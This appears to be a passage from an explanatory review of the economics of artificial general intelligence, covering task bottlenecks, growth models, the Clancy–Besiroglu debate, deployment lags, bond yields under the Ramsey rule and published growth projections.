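The larger estimates are optimistic because they assume that a redundant accountant can become an equally good nurse or electrician, and that AI labour is unlimited, even though chips will be scarce at first. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI added only nine times the existing input to each task, even full automation could raise output at most tenfold.

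### How strongly tasks depend on one another

Jones and Tonetti (2026) use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They cite studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which estimate elasticities of 0.3, 0.4 to 0.5, and 0.5 to 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because companies can also substitute capital for labour by automating another task. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a review with a higher range for the United States, 0.45 to 0.87. At an elasticity of 0.7, AI that left 10% of tasks to people would raise output about 2,000-fold if workers could move to those tasks.

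Computers provide further evidence. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its owners should earn a growing share of income. But Jones and Tonetti find that the share of US business income paid to information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. Computing became so cheap that people spent a smaller share of income on it even while using far more.

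This is good evidence that adding more of the same kind of computing runs into bottlenecks, but weaker evidence about AGI, because a chip that can also draft contracts and manage projects has many new uses. The share of tasks that AI can do may therefore matter more than the exact elasticity.

Jones and Tonetti estimate what unlimited AI would add in particular parts of the economy:

gain in output = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

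Here *s* is the automated tasks' share of the economy and σ is the elasticity. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so making it unlimited would add about 2% to output at an elasticity of 0.5 and less than 1% at 0.3. If cognitive labour accounts for a third of the economy, making all of it unlimited would add 50% at 0.5 and a little under 20% at 0.3. Spread over ten years, those gains would add 2 to 4 percentage points to annual growth.

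This last case is the closest to AGI that can do cognitive but not physical work, and the result is far from explosive. But the formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it assumes that displaced office workers produce nothing elsewhere and that AI researchers invent no better robots. If workers and machines could move freely to the remaining tasks, output would rise by about 80% at an elasticity of 0.3 and would more than double at 0.5. The effect of AI research is harder to estimate and could be much larger.

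### What changes if machines take over every task

A bottleneck disappears when a machine can do the work. How growth behaves on the way there depends on the pace of automation.

In the model by Aghion and colleagues, as in Korinek and Suh's scenario of steady growth, machines can take over a constant fraction of the *remaining* tasks each year without growth accelerating. People do fewer and fewer tasks but still earn about two thirds of all income, because their work is scarce and essential. This could explain why growth stayed so steady in the twentieth century despite so much automation.

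Suppose instead that machines take over 1% of the *original* tasks each year. With an elasticity of 0.5 and workers free to move between tasks, automating the first half quadruples output over fifty years, or 2.8% growth a year. Going from 90% to 95% of tasks automated quadruples output again in only five years, or 32% growth a year. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same reasoning to argue that strong bottlenecks may delay growth and then make it more sudden, because the last tasks to be automated are the ones limiting total output.

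Jones and Tonetti find that growth also depends on the last tasks to be automated when automation speeds up research as well as production. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If people must always do a few percent of tasks, growth first rises, then falls towards the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they set at 0.5% a year.

They simulate two speeds of automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of US business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

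The historical estimates behind these simulations are still preliminary. Jones and Tonetti asked an AI research tool to judge which tasks machines had taken over in each industry, decade by decade. They estimate from its answers that machines in US business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same kind of work. If the tool overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. Their work is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its timing.

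Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that even the faster simulation automates work too slowly, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. (The post cites 13% growth by 2040 in the faster simulation, so Jones and Tonetti's figures may have changed between versions.) The objection is reasonable if AGI arrives soon, because both simulations extrapolate automation rates from a period without AGI. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) replies in effect that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the bottleneck tasks. For example, a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion instantly.

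Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Coey (2025) argues that cost disease is compatible with large gains in living standards. If AI made medical advice and software almost free, people could be much better off even though those industries would then make up a small share of measured output.

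### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

Economists who doubt these models can look for early signs of accelerating growth in the data. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether cheap computing was about to make growth accelerate sharply. The cost of a standard computation fell by about 53% a year from 1940 to 2012. He argued that the effect on growth depends on whether information can easily replace other inputs in production and other goods in what people buy. If so, growth rises, perhaps extremely fast; otherwise, improvements in computing eventually stop affecting growth.

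Nordhaus derived six predictions from a model in which information capital can replace labour fairly easily, with an elasticity of 1.25 in his typical simulation. The model predicts that productivity growth should speed up, but it had been slowing. It also predicts that capital's share of income should rise towards 100%. According to Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, the best estimates had the opposite sign from the prediction in four of the six tests. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, which *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the paper, takes to mean not before 2100.

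The journal version, Nordhaus (2021), came out before ChatGPT, so all six tests are worth repeating on newer data. Jones and Tonetti do not repeat them, but they do report that capital's share of US business income was 35% in 1950, 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. The recent rise is in the direction Nordhaus's model predicts, but the falling share paid to computers points the other way. At the pace since 2000, capital's share would take about another 150 years to reach 100%.

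These tests are better at showing whether an acceleration has begun than at ruling out a later one. In Nordhaus's model, the elasticity is fixed and the economy approaches the singularity gradually, so the signs appear decades in advance. If AGI suddenly made machines good substitutes for people, the earlier data would give little warning.

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, but that this would not make productivity grow much faster. Nordhaus answered that if Simon was right about computers, productivity would probably grow much faster.

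### Nine objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine reasons why AI that can do most or all work might still not produce growth of 30% a year. They give each a verbal rating, which corresponds to a range of probabilities.

| Objection | Their main reply | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Governments would struggle to hold back something so valuable for decades | 10–33% |
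| Inputs that investment cannot expand quickly | Land and energy use could still grow about a hundredfold | 10–33% |
| Slow automation | It should take 40 years at most, and the last tasks bring the largest gains | 10–33% |
| AI that people cannot trust or control | It would have to leave a large share of tasks to people | 10–33% |
| Research harder than expected | More AI workers would raise output even without new technology | 1–10% |
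| Official statistics miss the growth | Past errors were small, and agencies would adapt | 10–33% |
| Preference for human work | It covers too small a share of what people buy | 1–10% |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | None of them replaced labour in general | 1–10% |
| Limits set by the laws of physics | The economy is still very far from them | 1–10% |

These ratings look less favourable to explosive growth when combined. If the nine obstacles were independent and each had the middle probability in its range, the chance that none blocked explosive growth would be about 24%. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance at about 50% because they think the obstacles are correlated. For example, if intelligence is very good at getting around bottlenecks, it should help with several obstacles at once. Their higher estimate depends heavily on such a common cause, which nobody has measured.

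**Regulation.** Governments could restrict large training runs, prevent developers from using certain data, or require human supervision in courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu expect such rules to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. As training becomes cheaper, enforcement would require more and more surveillance. They also note that England banned skilled workers from emigrating and companies from exporting key machines from the 1780s to the 1840s, but smugglers took both abroad.

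The English example is about keeping a technology from other countries, which is harder than limiting its use at home. A hospital, for example, cannot secretly replace its surgeons with unlicensed machines. Cheaper training would help someone evade a limit on building AI, but it would not change the rules about who may prescribe drugs or approve a bridge. Competition between countries is a better reason to doubt that regulation would last. A government that sees a rival growing at 20% a year will be under pressure to relax its own rules, though that pressure could take many years to build up.

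**Physical inputs.** Built-up land covers about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the Sun as people use. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold even if technology never used land or energy more efficiently. At 30% a year, that increase would take about 18 years, which is long enough to count as explosive growth.

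But these figures concern how large the economy could become, not how quickly it could get there. As a precedent for fast growth, Erdil and Besiroglu cite China, where growth stayed near 10% a year for a long period and once reached about 15%. To grow at 30%, the world would have to double that peak. China also caught up partly by using machines and methods that other countries had already developed, and the world as a whole would have nobody to copy. However, it would have AI and robots to help with construction, which China did not.

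**Preference for human work.** People still pay to watch human chess players, although computers play better. They may also prefer human teachers, therapists and judges. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that people have such preferences for 5% to 10% of tasks, and estimate that automating the rest would still raise output by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. In their pessimistic case, where people insist on human work for 25% of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one third, output rises eightfold. Even then, growth would average at least 30% a year if the change took less than eight years.

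The estimate of 5% to 10% is little more than a guess, and the share could change as people become richer. If everything a machine can make is nearly free, people may spend most of their money on what only people can provide. Unlike the other objections, this one cannot be removed by better technology. Output could rise enormously, but measured growth would later slow to the rate at which human services improve. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that chip production, energy use and military power could still keep growing quickly.

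**Slow experiments.** In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy raises an objection that is not among the nine. He argues that researchers have to wait for diseases to progress, crops to grow and rockets to fly, however cleverly they plan. Besiroglu answers that with a thousand times more research effort, people could test a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one a year, choose more informative experiments, and replace some with simulations.

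This would help most where the physics is well understood, as in designing engines and chips. It would help less where each experiment depends on the result of the last, or where researchers need to see what happens to patients over ten years. For example, if a drug takes three years of laboratory work and seven years of trials, AI that finished the laboratory work instantly would still leave seven years of trials. Medicine would then progress about 1.4 times as fast, unless regulators accepted shorter trials.

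### The Clancy and Besiroglu debate

Clancy and Besiroglu both assume that AI can do most or all of the tasks people do. They define explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, lasting at least a decade. Besiroglu gives it a 65% chance and Clancy 10% to 20%.

Clancy accepts that AI will probably raise growth and that the standard models allow explosive growth. His main evidence against an explosion is the past century, when machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and human calculators. Rising wages gave companies a growing incentive to automate the remaining work, and they spent far more on research, but growth didn't speed up. He sees no clear reason why automating cognitive work should be different.

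Besiroglu agrees that explosive growth most likely requires automation to accelerate or become complete, but he thinks AI will make this happen. Earlier machines each replaced a small part of production, and engineers had to design every one and reorganise the work around it. A sufficiently general AI, by contrast, could take over many tasks at once, and its developers could extend its abilities largely by adding compute. He expects that once there is enough compute to automate the first 20% of tasks, there will be enough for 90% within a few decades at most.

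So the main question is whether AI will take over tasks much faster than earlier machines did. Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks", each affecting only part of the economy. A missing material might hold back one industry, while a licensing rule or a lack of training data holds back another. Some jobs have no written record, so even an AGI with a robot body might have to learn them at the pace of a human apprentice. He also expects some AI work to cancel out, as when rival companies use AI to advertise against each other or fight over patents.

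Besiroglu replies that a scarce resource can stop growth only if the economy needs it, nobody can find a substitute, and nobody can increase the supply about tenfold. This is a fair test of a single resource, but Clancy argues that many small obstacles add up. He admits that he can't list most of them in advance, which makes his view hard to test before AGI arrives.

They also disagree about how far to trust economic models outside the conditions they were built for. Clancy would trust the models to predict that growth will speed up, but not much else. By the end, Besiroglu says anything from 25% to 75% is a reasonable balance, and the bottom of that range is close to Clancy's upper figure.

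### Why useful technologies spread slowly

A deployment lag is the time between the first AGI and its wide use in the economy. Earlier technologies had long lags. For example, tractors gradually replaced horses on American farms between 1910 and 1960, according to research that Aghion and colleagues cite.

Electricity shows why this can take so long. Many factory owners first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. The larger gains came when they gave every machine its own motor and could arrange the factory around the flow of work. Owners often waited for old buildings and equipment to wear out before making this change, so the main effect on productivity came about four decades after the first power stations.

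Computers followed a similar course. Companies bought them in large numbers in the 1970s and 1980s, but economists struggled to find the benefit in productivity figures. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute part of this to poor measurement. Companies also had to write software, retrain staff and change how they worked, and these costs came years before most of the benefits.

AI could spread faster than either. Companies can use it on the computers and networks they already have. If one copy learns to process insurance claims, its developer can offer the same skill to every insurer the next day. An AGI that can do a whole job may also require less reorganisation than a tool that does part of one, because a manager could give it the same instructions as a new employee. It could even help plan the reorganisation.

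Several obstacles would slow the adoption of AI. A company has to give the AI access to its records and decide who is liable for the AI's mistakes. The staff it would replace may know things about customers and equipment that nobody has written down. Physical work needs robots, which factories have to build one at a time, and there may not be enough chips to serve everyone who wants an AI worker. Adoption will probably be fastest in software and other online work, and slowest in construction, health care and government. If the slower sectors complement the faster ones, they will hold back total output for longer than their size suggests.

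### Delayed growth and permanently slower growth

Some of these obstacles would keep growth low indefinitely, while others would only delay its rise. If people always insist on human work for essential services, or AI never learns a tenth of the necessary tasks, growth eventually slows to the pace of the work humans still do. If research becomes harder fast enough, or land runs short early, growth might never reach 30%. Licensing rules, construction times, slow experiments and company reorganisation usually only cause delays, because people can change the rules and finish the construction, experiments and reorganisation.

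A delay would refute the claim that fast growth is coming soon, even if every model of explosive growth is correct about the 2060s. But AGI would still eventually cause explosive growth unless a permanent limit took effect before growth became explosive.

A long enough delay can also lower the peak growth rate. Suppose AI eventually raises output 10,000-fold. Growth would average 30% a year if this took 35 years, but only 12% if it took 80. Growth of 12% would still be faster than the world economy has ever grown, but it would not count as explosive.

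It may be hard to tell which kind of obstacle is limiting growth. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on historical automation, growth is almost the same for the first 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people keep a few percent of tasks forever. Growth then explodes in the first case and slows in the second, so we could not tell from several decades of moderate growth after AGI which to expect.

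## What the arrival date means for growth over the next ten years

Suppose that the first AGI appears at the start of 2030, that companies need two years to put it to wide use, and that the world economy then grows 10% a year. Between the start of 2026 and the start of 2036, output would grow 2% a year for six years and 10% a year for four:

1.02⁶ × 1.10⁴ = 1.65

The economy would be 65% larger after ten years, which is average growth of 5.1% a year. If AGI arrived in 2045 instead, growth would stay at 2% a year for the whole decade, and the economy would be only 22% larger in 2036.

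The 10% is an assumption, and the two-year lag is short by historical standards. The table shows average growth over the decade for other values, with AGI still arriving in 2030.

| Growth once AGI is in wide use | No lag | Two-year lag | Four-year lag | Six-year lag or longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 6.7% | 5.1% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 18.0% | 12.4% | 7.1% | 2.0% |

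Only the date of wide use matters in this calculation. AGI in 2034 with no adoption lag gives the same result as AGI in 2030 with a four-year lag. Someone who is sure of AGI by 2030 but expects hospitals, builders and governments to take six years to adopt it should therefore forecast the same growth to 2036 as someone who expects AGI in 2045.

Growth would also probably rise gradually. If it rose by two percentage points a year from 2032, reaching 10% in the last year of the decade, it would average 4.0% over the decade, compared with 5.1% if it jumped to 10% in 2032.

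### A spread of dates

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so a forecast should average over several possible dates. Suppose there is a 20% chance of AGI in 2030, a 20% chance in 2033, and a 60% chance that it comes too late to affect the decade. If growth stays at 2% a year until two years after AGI arrives and is 10% a year after that, output in 2036 would be 1.65, 1.31 or 1.22 times its 2026 level. The probability-weighted average is 1.32, or growth of 2.8% a year.

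The most likely result is still 2% growth a year, because AGI arrives too late in most cases. Even if growth after deployment were 30%, which would raise the average to 5.4% a year, the most likely result would remain 2%. A forecast needs both figures, because the average alone makes an ordinary decade sound unlikely, while the 2% figure leaves out a 20% chance of a very unusual decade.

Published forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ enough to change expected growth over the next ten years. The median date is in the 2040s for AI Impacts' researchers and 2050 for the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, both outside the decade. Metaculus's date of October 2032 would leave a little over a year of fast growth after a two-year lag, so growth over the decade would average about 3% a year.

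### Investment and saving before AGI arrives

Expectations of AGI can change the economy years before anyone builds it. A company that expects AGI in 2030 will want data centres in 2028, and statisticians count data centres as output during construction, even if the buildings are never used.

Large technology companies have already increased their investment sharply. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compares the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle with US GDP. Their spending rose from 0.6% of GDP in 2022 to 1.2% in 2025, and company forecasts imply 2.4% in 2026. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP during the late-1990s boom. The comparison is rough because not all of the five companies' spending is on AI or in the United States.

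US GDP grew 2.2% over the year to the last quarter of 2025. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate by the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of this, or 0.4 percentage points. Growth without AI might still have exceeded 1.8%, because some of the money and workers would have gone to other projects. Imports also complicate such estimates. A server from Taiwan adds to US investment, but statisticians subtract it as an import, so it adds almost nothing to US GDP until someone uses it.

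Investment directly raises the growth rate only while it is rising faster than the economy. If AI spending stayed at 2.4% of GDP, it would add about 0.05 points a year to growth in an economy growing at 2%. If it fell back to 1.2% within a year, it would subtract more than a point from that year's growth, before counting any offsetting fall in imports. If AGI arrives late, the economy could therefore boom for the next few years and then slump, with growth still averaging close to 2% over the decade.

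Saving may change too. People who expect to be much richer in 2036 have less reason to save in 2026, while people who expect to lose their jobs have more. If the first group's effect is larger, saving falls just as companies want to borrow more, and interest rates rise. Higher rates discourage other investment, such as housing, so part of the AI boom displaces activity in the rest of the economy.

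Central bankers disagree about AI's overall effect on interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, quote Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, who expects stronger investment and lower saving to push rates up. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, argues that AI will lower production costs and inflation, which would let the central bank keep rates lower for some time. Both expect higher productivity. The two effects could occur together, because Barr is describing the competition for savings and Warsh is describing the danger of overheating.

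### The Ramsey rule

If investors expected explosive growth, long-term interest rates should show it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from the Ramsey rule, a standard result about how people spread their spending over time:

*r* = ρ + *g* / σ

Here *r* is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and ρ measures how much people prefer spending now to spending later. In this formula, σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another, not how easily machines replace workers.

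People benefit less from an extra dollar when they are rich than when they are poor, so someone who expects to be far richer in 20 years would like to borrow now and repay then. If most people want to do this, there are too few lenders, and the interest rate rises until enough people agree to lend.

The simplest version uses log utility, in which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction and σ equals 1. With a time preference of 1%, the real interest rate is 3% if growth is 2% and 31% if growth is 30%, which is far above any rate rich countries have had.

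An AI that might kill everyone should also raise interest rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. This risk raises ρ in the formula. Stock prices are harder to interpret, because fast growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and extinction would end them.

In the forum post that came before the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

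The later paper also tests the theory on past data, using the yields of inflation-linked bonds, which measure real rates directly, and surveys of expected inflation and growth in 89 countries. Higher expected growth went with higher real rates, and higher long-term rates were followed by faster growth. But these data cover ordinary changes in growth, so nobody can check whether the relationship would hold at 30% growth.

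### How much a modest chance would move yields

Investors who are unsure about AGI should demand a return much lower than 31%. Consider a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years. Growth is 2% for the first ten years. It then has probability *p* of jumping to 30% for the remaining twenty, and otherwise stays at 2%.

After twenty years of the boom, people would consume about 270 times as much as they would have without it, if growth compounds continuously. Under log utility, a dollar would then be worth only 1/270 as much to them. The bond's real yield today is therefore:

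yield = 3% − ln(1 − *p* + *p* / 270) / 30

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a jump to 10% growth.

| Chance of the jump | 30-year real yield, jump to 30% | 30-year real yield, jump to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.35% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| Certain | 21.7% | 8.3% |

A 10% chance of the most dramatic boom in history adds only about a third of a percentage point to the yield on a 30-year bond. The bond's payment would be nearly worthless to the investor if the boom came, but there is a 90% chance that it won't, in which case the payment is worth as much as before. The bond's price therefore falls by about 10%, which spread over 30 years is about a third of a percentage point a year. A 10% chance of extinction after ten years would have almost the same effect.

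Low real yields are therefore good evidence that investors as a group don't consider explosive growth nearly certain, but much weaker evidence that they rule it out. Yields are also better evidence about growth than about AGI. Chow and colleagues define aligned transformative AI as AI that does what people want and raises growth above 30% a year. If AGI arrived in 2030 and growth rose only to 3%, yields would barely change.

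A bond's maturity also matters. In this example the boom begins after ten years, so a ten-year bond would yield 3% even if the boom were certain.

### Objections to the interest-rate argument

**Uncertainty.** People save more when they can't predict their future income. Chow and colleagues give a version of the rule that includes this:

*r* = ρ + *g* / σ − Var / (2σ²)

Var is the variance of consumption growth. Under log utility, a standard deviation of ten percentage points in that growth lowers the real rate by half a point. News about AI that raises expected growth could therefore lower rates if it also makes growth much harder to predict.

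Wachter and Wachter find nearly this result. In their model, long-run growth averages about 7% a year but with large risks. The interest rate on safe loans rises by only about half a percentage point, while the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by about three points, so much of the effect appears in the stock market rather than in interest rates.

The Ramsey rule treats the population as one average person. If AGI makes company owners richer and wage earners poorer, worried workers may want safe bonds even while total output grows rapidly. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca that models this. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero.

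An earlier model by the same economist gives the opposite result. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that each household's share of AI labour will depend on its wealth when transformative AI arrives. In the model, households compete to build wealth before that date, which raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. Nobody knows who will own the machines, and the two models differ mainly in their assumptions about this.

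**New goods and status.** The rule also assumes that an extra dollar means less to people as they grow richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that there is more than one kind of economic growth. Chow and colleagues discuss two exceptions. If AI keeps inventing things that people badly want, such as cures for ageing, an extra dollar could mean as much to richer people as it does to us. If people care only about how much they have relative to their neighbours, growth that lifts everyone equally gives them no reason to save less.

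Investors may be wrong about when AGI will arrive. Normally, someone who spots such an error can profit by trading on it, which helps correct the price. Here the profit is unattractive because someone who borrows heavily in expectation of AGI collects it when almost everyone is rich or everyone is dead. If AGI is late, that person pays interest for decades. Pricing errors could therefore last longer than usual.

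### Yields in late 2026 and their response to AI news

The 30-year US Treasury bond yielded 5.295% on 23 November 2026, up 0.6 percentage points in a year, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). This nominal yield includes compensation for inflation, so it can't be compared with the real yields in the table. If investors expect inflation of 2% to 3% a year, the real yield is between 2.3% and 3.3%.

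That range fits a small chance of explosive growth better than an even chance, but this conclusion depends on the normal rate we assume. With no time preference, the Ramsey rule gives a normal rate of 2% instead of 3%, and a real yield of 2.8% would then imply a chance of about 21%. Nobody knows the normal rate to within a percentage point, so we can't use yields to tell a 5% chance from a 20% one.

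Long-term yields also rise for reasons unrelated to AGI. Bloomberg's *US 10-Year Yield Set for Historic Run Above 5% on Fed Cycle* (2026) attributes November's high yields mostly to persistent inflation, expected Federal Reserve rate increases and large government deficits. It also lists heavy borrowing by companies that build AI data centres. This borrowing adds to the competition for savings that Barr described, and it can raise yields even if investors don't expect explosive growth.

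To isolate AI's effect on bond yields, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters predicted an earlier arrival of general AI.

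On the simple theory, good news about AI should have raised yields. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. An extreme outcome means either extinction or such abundance that nobody needs money. Taken literally, thirty such releases would have lowered expected growth by about 1.5 points a year, which is hard to believe because investors were investing heavily in AI at the time.

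The study also offers other explanations that are consistent with a rise in expected growth. The gains may go to wealthy people who save most of what they earn, or faster growth may make the US government more likely to repay its debts. The data don't show which explanation is right. The study provides stronger evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI than of what they expect from it.

Christensen and Rudebusch asked whether AI explains the rise in the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many US estimates of this rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They took four such estimates and added up the changes in each over the three days around every AI release. All four fell, by totals of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise since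 2020, and the rest is unexplained.

A short window around a model's release can't capture a belief that builds gradually, and most people who follow AI know roughly what a model can do before it comes out. But anyone who cites the recent rise in interest rates as evidence that markets now expect AGI has to explain why rates fell when the AI news was best. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview with one of the economists behind the original argument, still leaves open why Silicon Valley's growth expectations have not shown up in interest rates.

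### Adoption and productivity so far

AI deployment has been gradual. The share of US firms telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that rate, six percentage points a year, the share would reach 80% in about 2036.

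The Census figures are a poor guide to how fast AGI would spread. The survey question counts a firm as using AI even if only one person there drafts emails with a chatbot, so it can overstate how much work AI does. But a system that could do a whole job would give firms a much stronger reason to adopt it than today's tools do. The figures are more useful for checking claims that deployment is already nearly complete.

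Large companies are adopting AI faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%. Either the benefits take more than a year to reach profits, as they did with electricity and computers, or competition forces companies to pass them on to customers, or they are small.

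Programming is the best place to look for early gains, because AI is unusually good at it and software needs no factories. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports Demirer, Musolff and Yang's finding that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads.

Each stage of software development seems to have its own bottleneck. Programmers write code almost three times as fast, but someone still has to decide what to build, test it and approve it. More releases then compete for the same amount of users' time. An economist would see a productivity boom in lines of code but no change in downloads. However, downloads exclude software that companies write for their own use, where some of the largest gains may be.

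None of this has yet visibly changed the trend in total output. US GDP grew 2.2% at the end of 2025, close to the baseline in the two cases above, even with the help of AI investment. We would expect this whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2045, because even in the 2030 case growth stays at 2% until 2032.

### Gains that GDP may miss

Real GDP is the market value of final goods and services, adjusted for changes in prices. AI can make people better off in ways that real GDP captures late or not at all.

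Suppose someone pays a lawyer $300 to write a letter. A year later, she gets an equally good letter from a chatbot for $1 and spends the other $299 on a weekend away. Her total spending is the same, but she now gets a trip as well as the letter. Measured real GDP rises only if statisticians treat the chatbot's letter as the same product at a lower price. If they treat it as a new and unrelated product, they record no fall in prices and miss the gain.

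Free services are even harder to measure in GDP. If a patient gets a correct diagnosis for free and skips the doctor, spending on medicine falls, even though she is just as healthy and has saved an afternoon. GDP also excludes unpaid work at home, so an AI that plans meals and fills in school forms adds only its subscription price.

Timing also distorts measured productivity. When a company spends a year reorganising its work around AI, it pays staff to write instructions, clean up records and learn new routines. Statisticians count much of this spending as an ordinary cost, not an investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low during the reorganisation and too high later, when the company benefits from the unrecorded investment.

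GDP can also make AI look more valuable than it is, because GDP doesn't subtract the wear on machines. If chips last four years, an economy has to spend a quarter of their value every year to keep its computing power constant, and GDP counts the replacements as output.

These errors are probably too small to hide the early case for long. An economy that really grew 10% a year would build far more factories, power stations and houses, which statisticians count fairly well. The errors matter more when estimating small effects, such as whether AI has so far added 0.2 or 0.6 percentage points to growth.

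### Projections that assume AGI and projections that don't

The lowest well-known projection comes from MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would profitably take over within ten years, about 4.6%, by an average cost saving of about 14%. This gives a total productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade.

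*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report, compares two hypothetical futures from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people work and do research. In Agent World, AI agents completely replace workers and researchers, and companies can make more agents by buying more computers.

| Projection | What it assumes about AI | Period | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|---|
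| Acemoglu | Takes over about 5% of tasks | Ten years | 0.7% more productivity in total |
| Sytsma, Tool World | Assists people but never replaces them | 2025–2045 | About 0.2 points a year above baseline |
| Wachter and Wachter, moderate case | One jump in AI productivity, already under way | To 2030 | 5 points in total |
| Sytsma, Agent World | Replaces people at all work | 2025–2045 | 3.8 points a year more than Tool World |
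| Wachter and Wachter, fastest case | Further jumps of the same size | To 2030 | 40 to 58 points in total |

The top and bottom rows of this table are compatible because they cover different scenarios. Acemoglu estimated the effect of AI like that of the early 2020s if it spread through a small part of the economy. Sytsma describes an economy in which AGI already exists, its safety problems are solved and there is no political resistance. He presents the result as an upper bound, not a prediction.

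Sytsma ran his model many times with different assumptions, such as how many agents a given computer can run. Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, but the median was 2.6, so a few very fast runs pull up the average. Those runs probably also explain why he finds Agent World's economy three to four times larger by 2045, since an advantage of 3.8 points compounded over twenty years would make it only about twice as large. In about 2% of the runs, Tool World grew faster because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

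Until 2036, growth in Agent World is less dramatic than these figures suggest. The fastest growth comes after 2040, and only in runs where agents make up more than 90% of researchers. When their share is between 10% and 50%, the gain is marginal. So even in a model built to show the largest possible benefit, AGI in the late 2020s doesn't usually transform the economy within ten years. Sytsma still estimates, with great uncertainty, that bringing Agent World forward by one year would be worth about 60% of a year's GDP.

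Wachter and Wachter instead work backwards from investment. They assume that the five companies expect at least to break even, and ask how productive AI would have to become to justify the spending planned to 2027. They find that the AI sector's productivity would have to rise 2.7-fold, which by itself would add 5 percentage points to US output by 2030. Further jumps of the same size in 2028 and 2029, each with a 50% chance, would add much more.

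The calculation's weakest assumption is that the companies are right. Telecommunications companies in the 1990s also expected to break even, and many went bankrupt. The calculation therefore shows how much growth the companies need to break even, which is more than Acemoglu expects and far less than explosive growth.

These smaller effects apply to the late case too. If AGI arrives in 2045 but AI adds 5% to output by 2030, average growth over the decade would be 2.5% instead of 2%. With Acemoglu's estimate, it would be about 2.1%.

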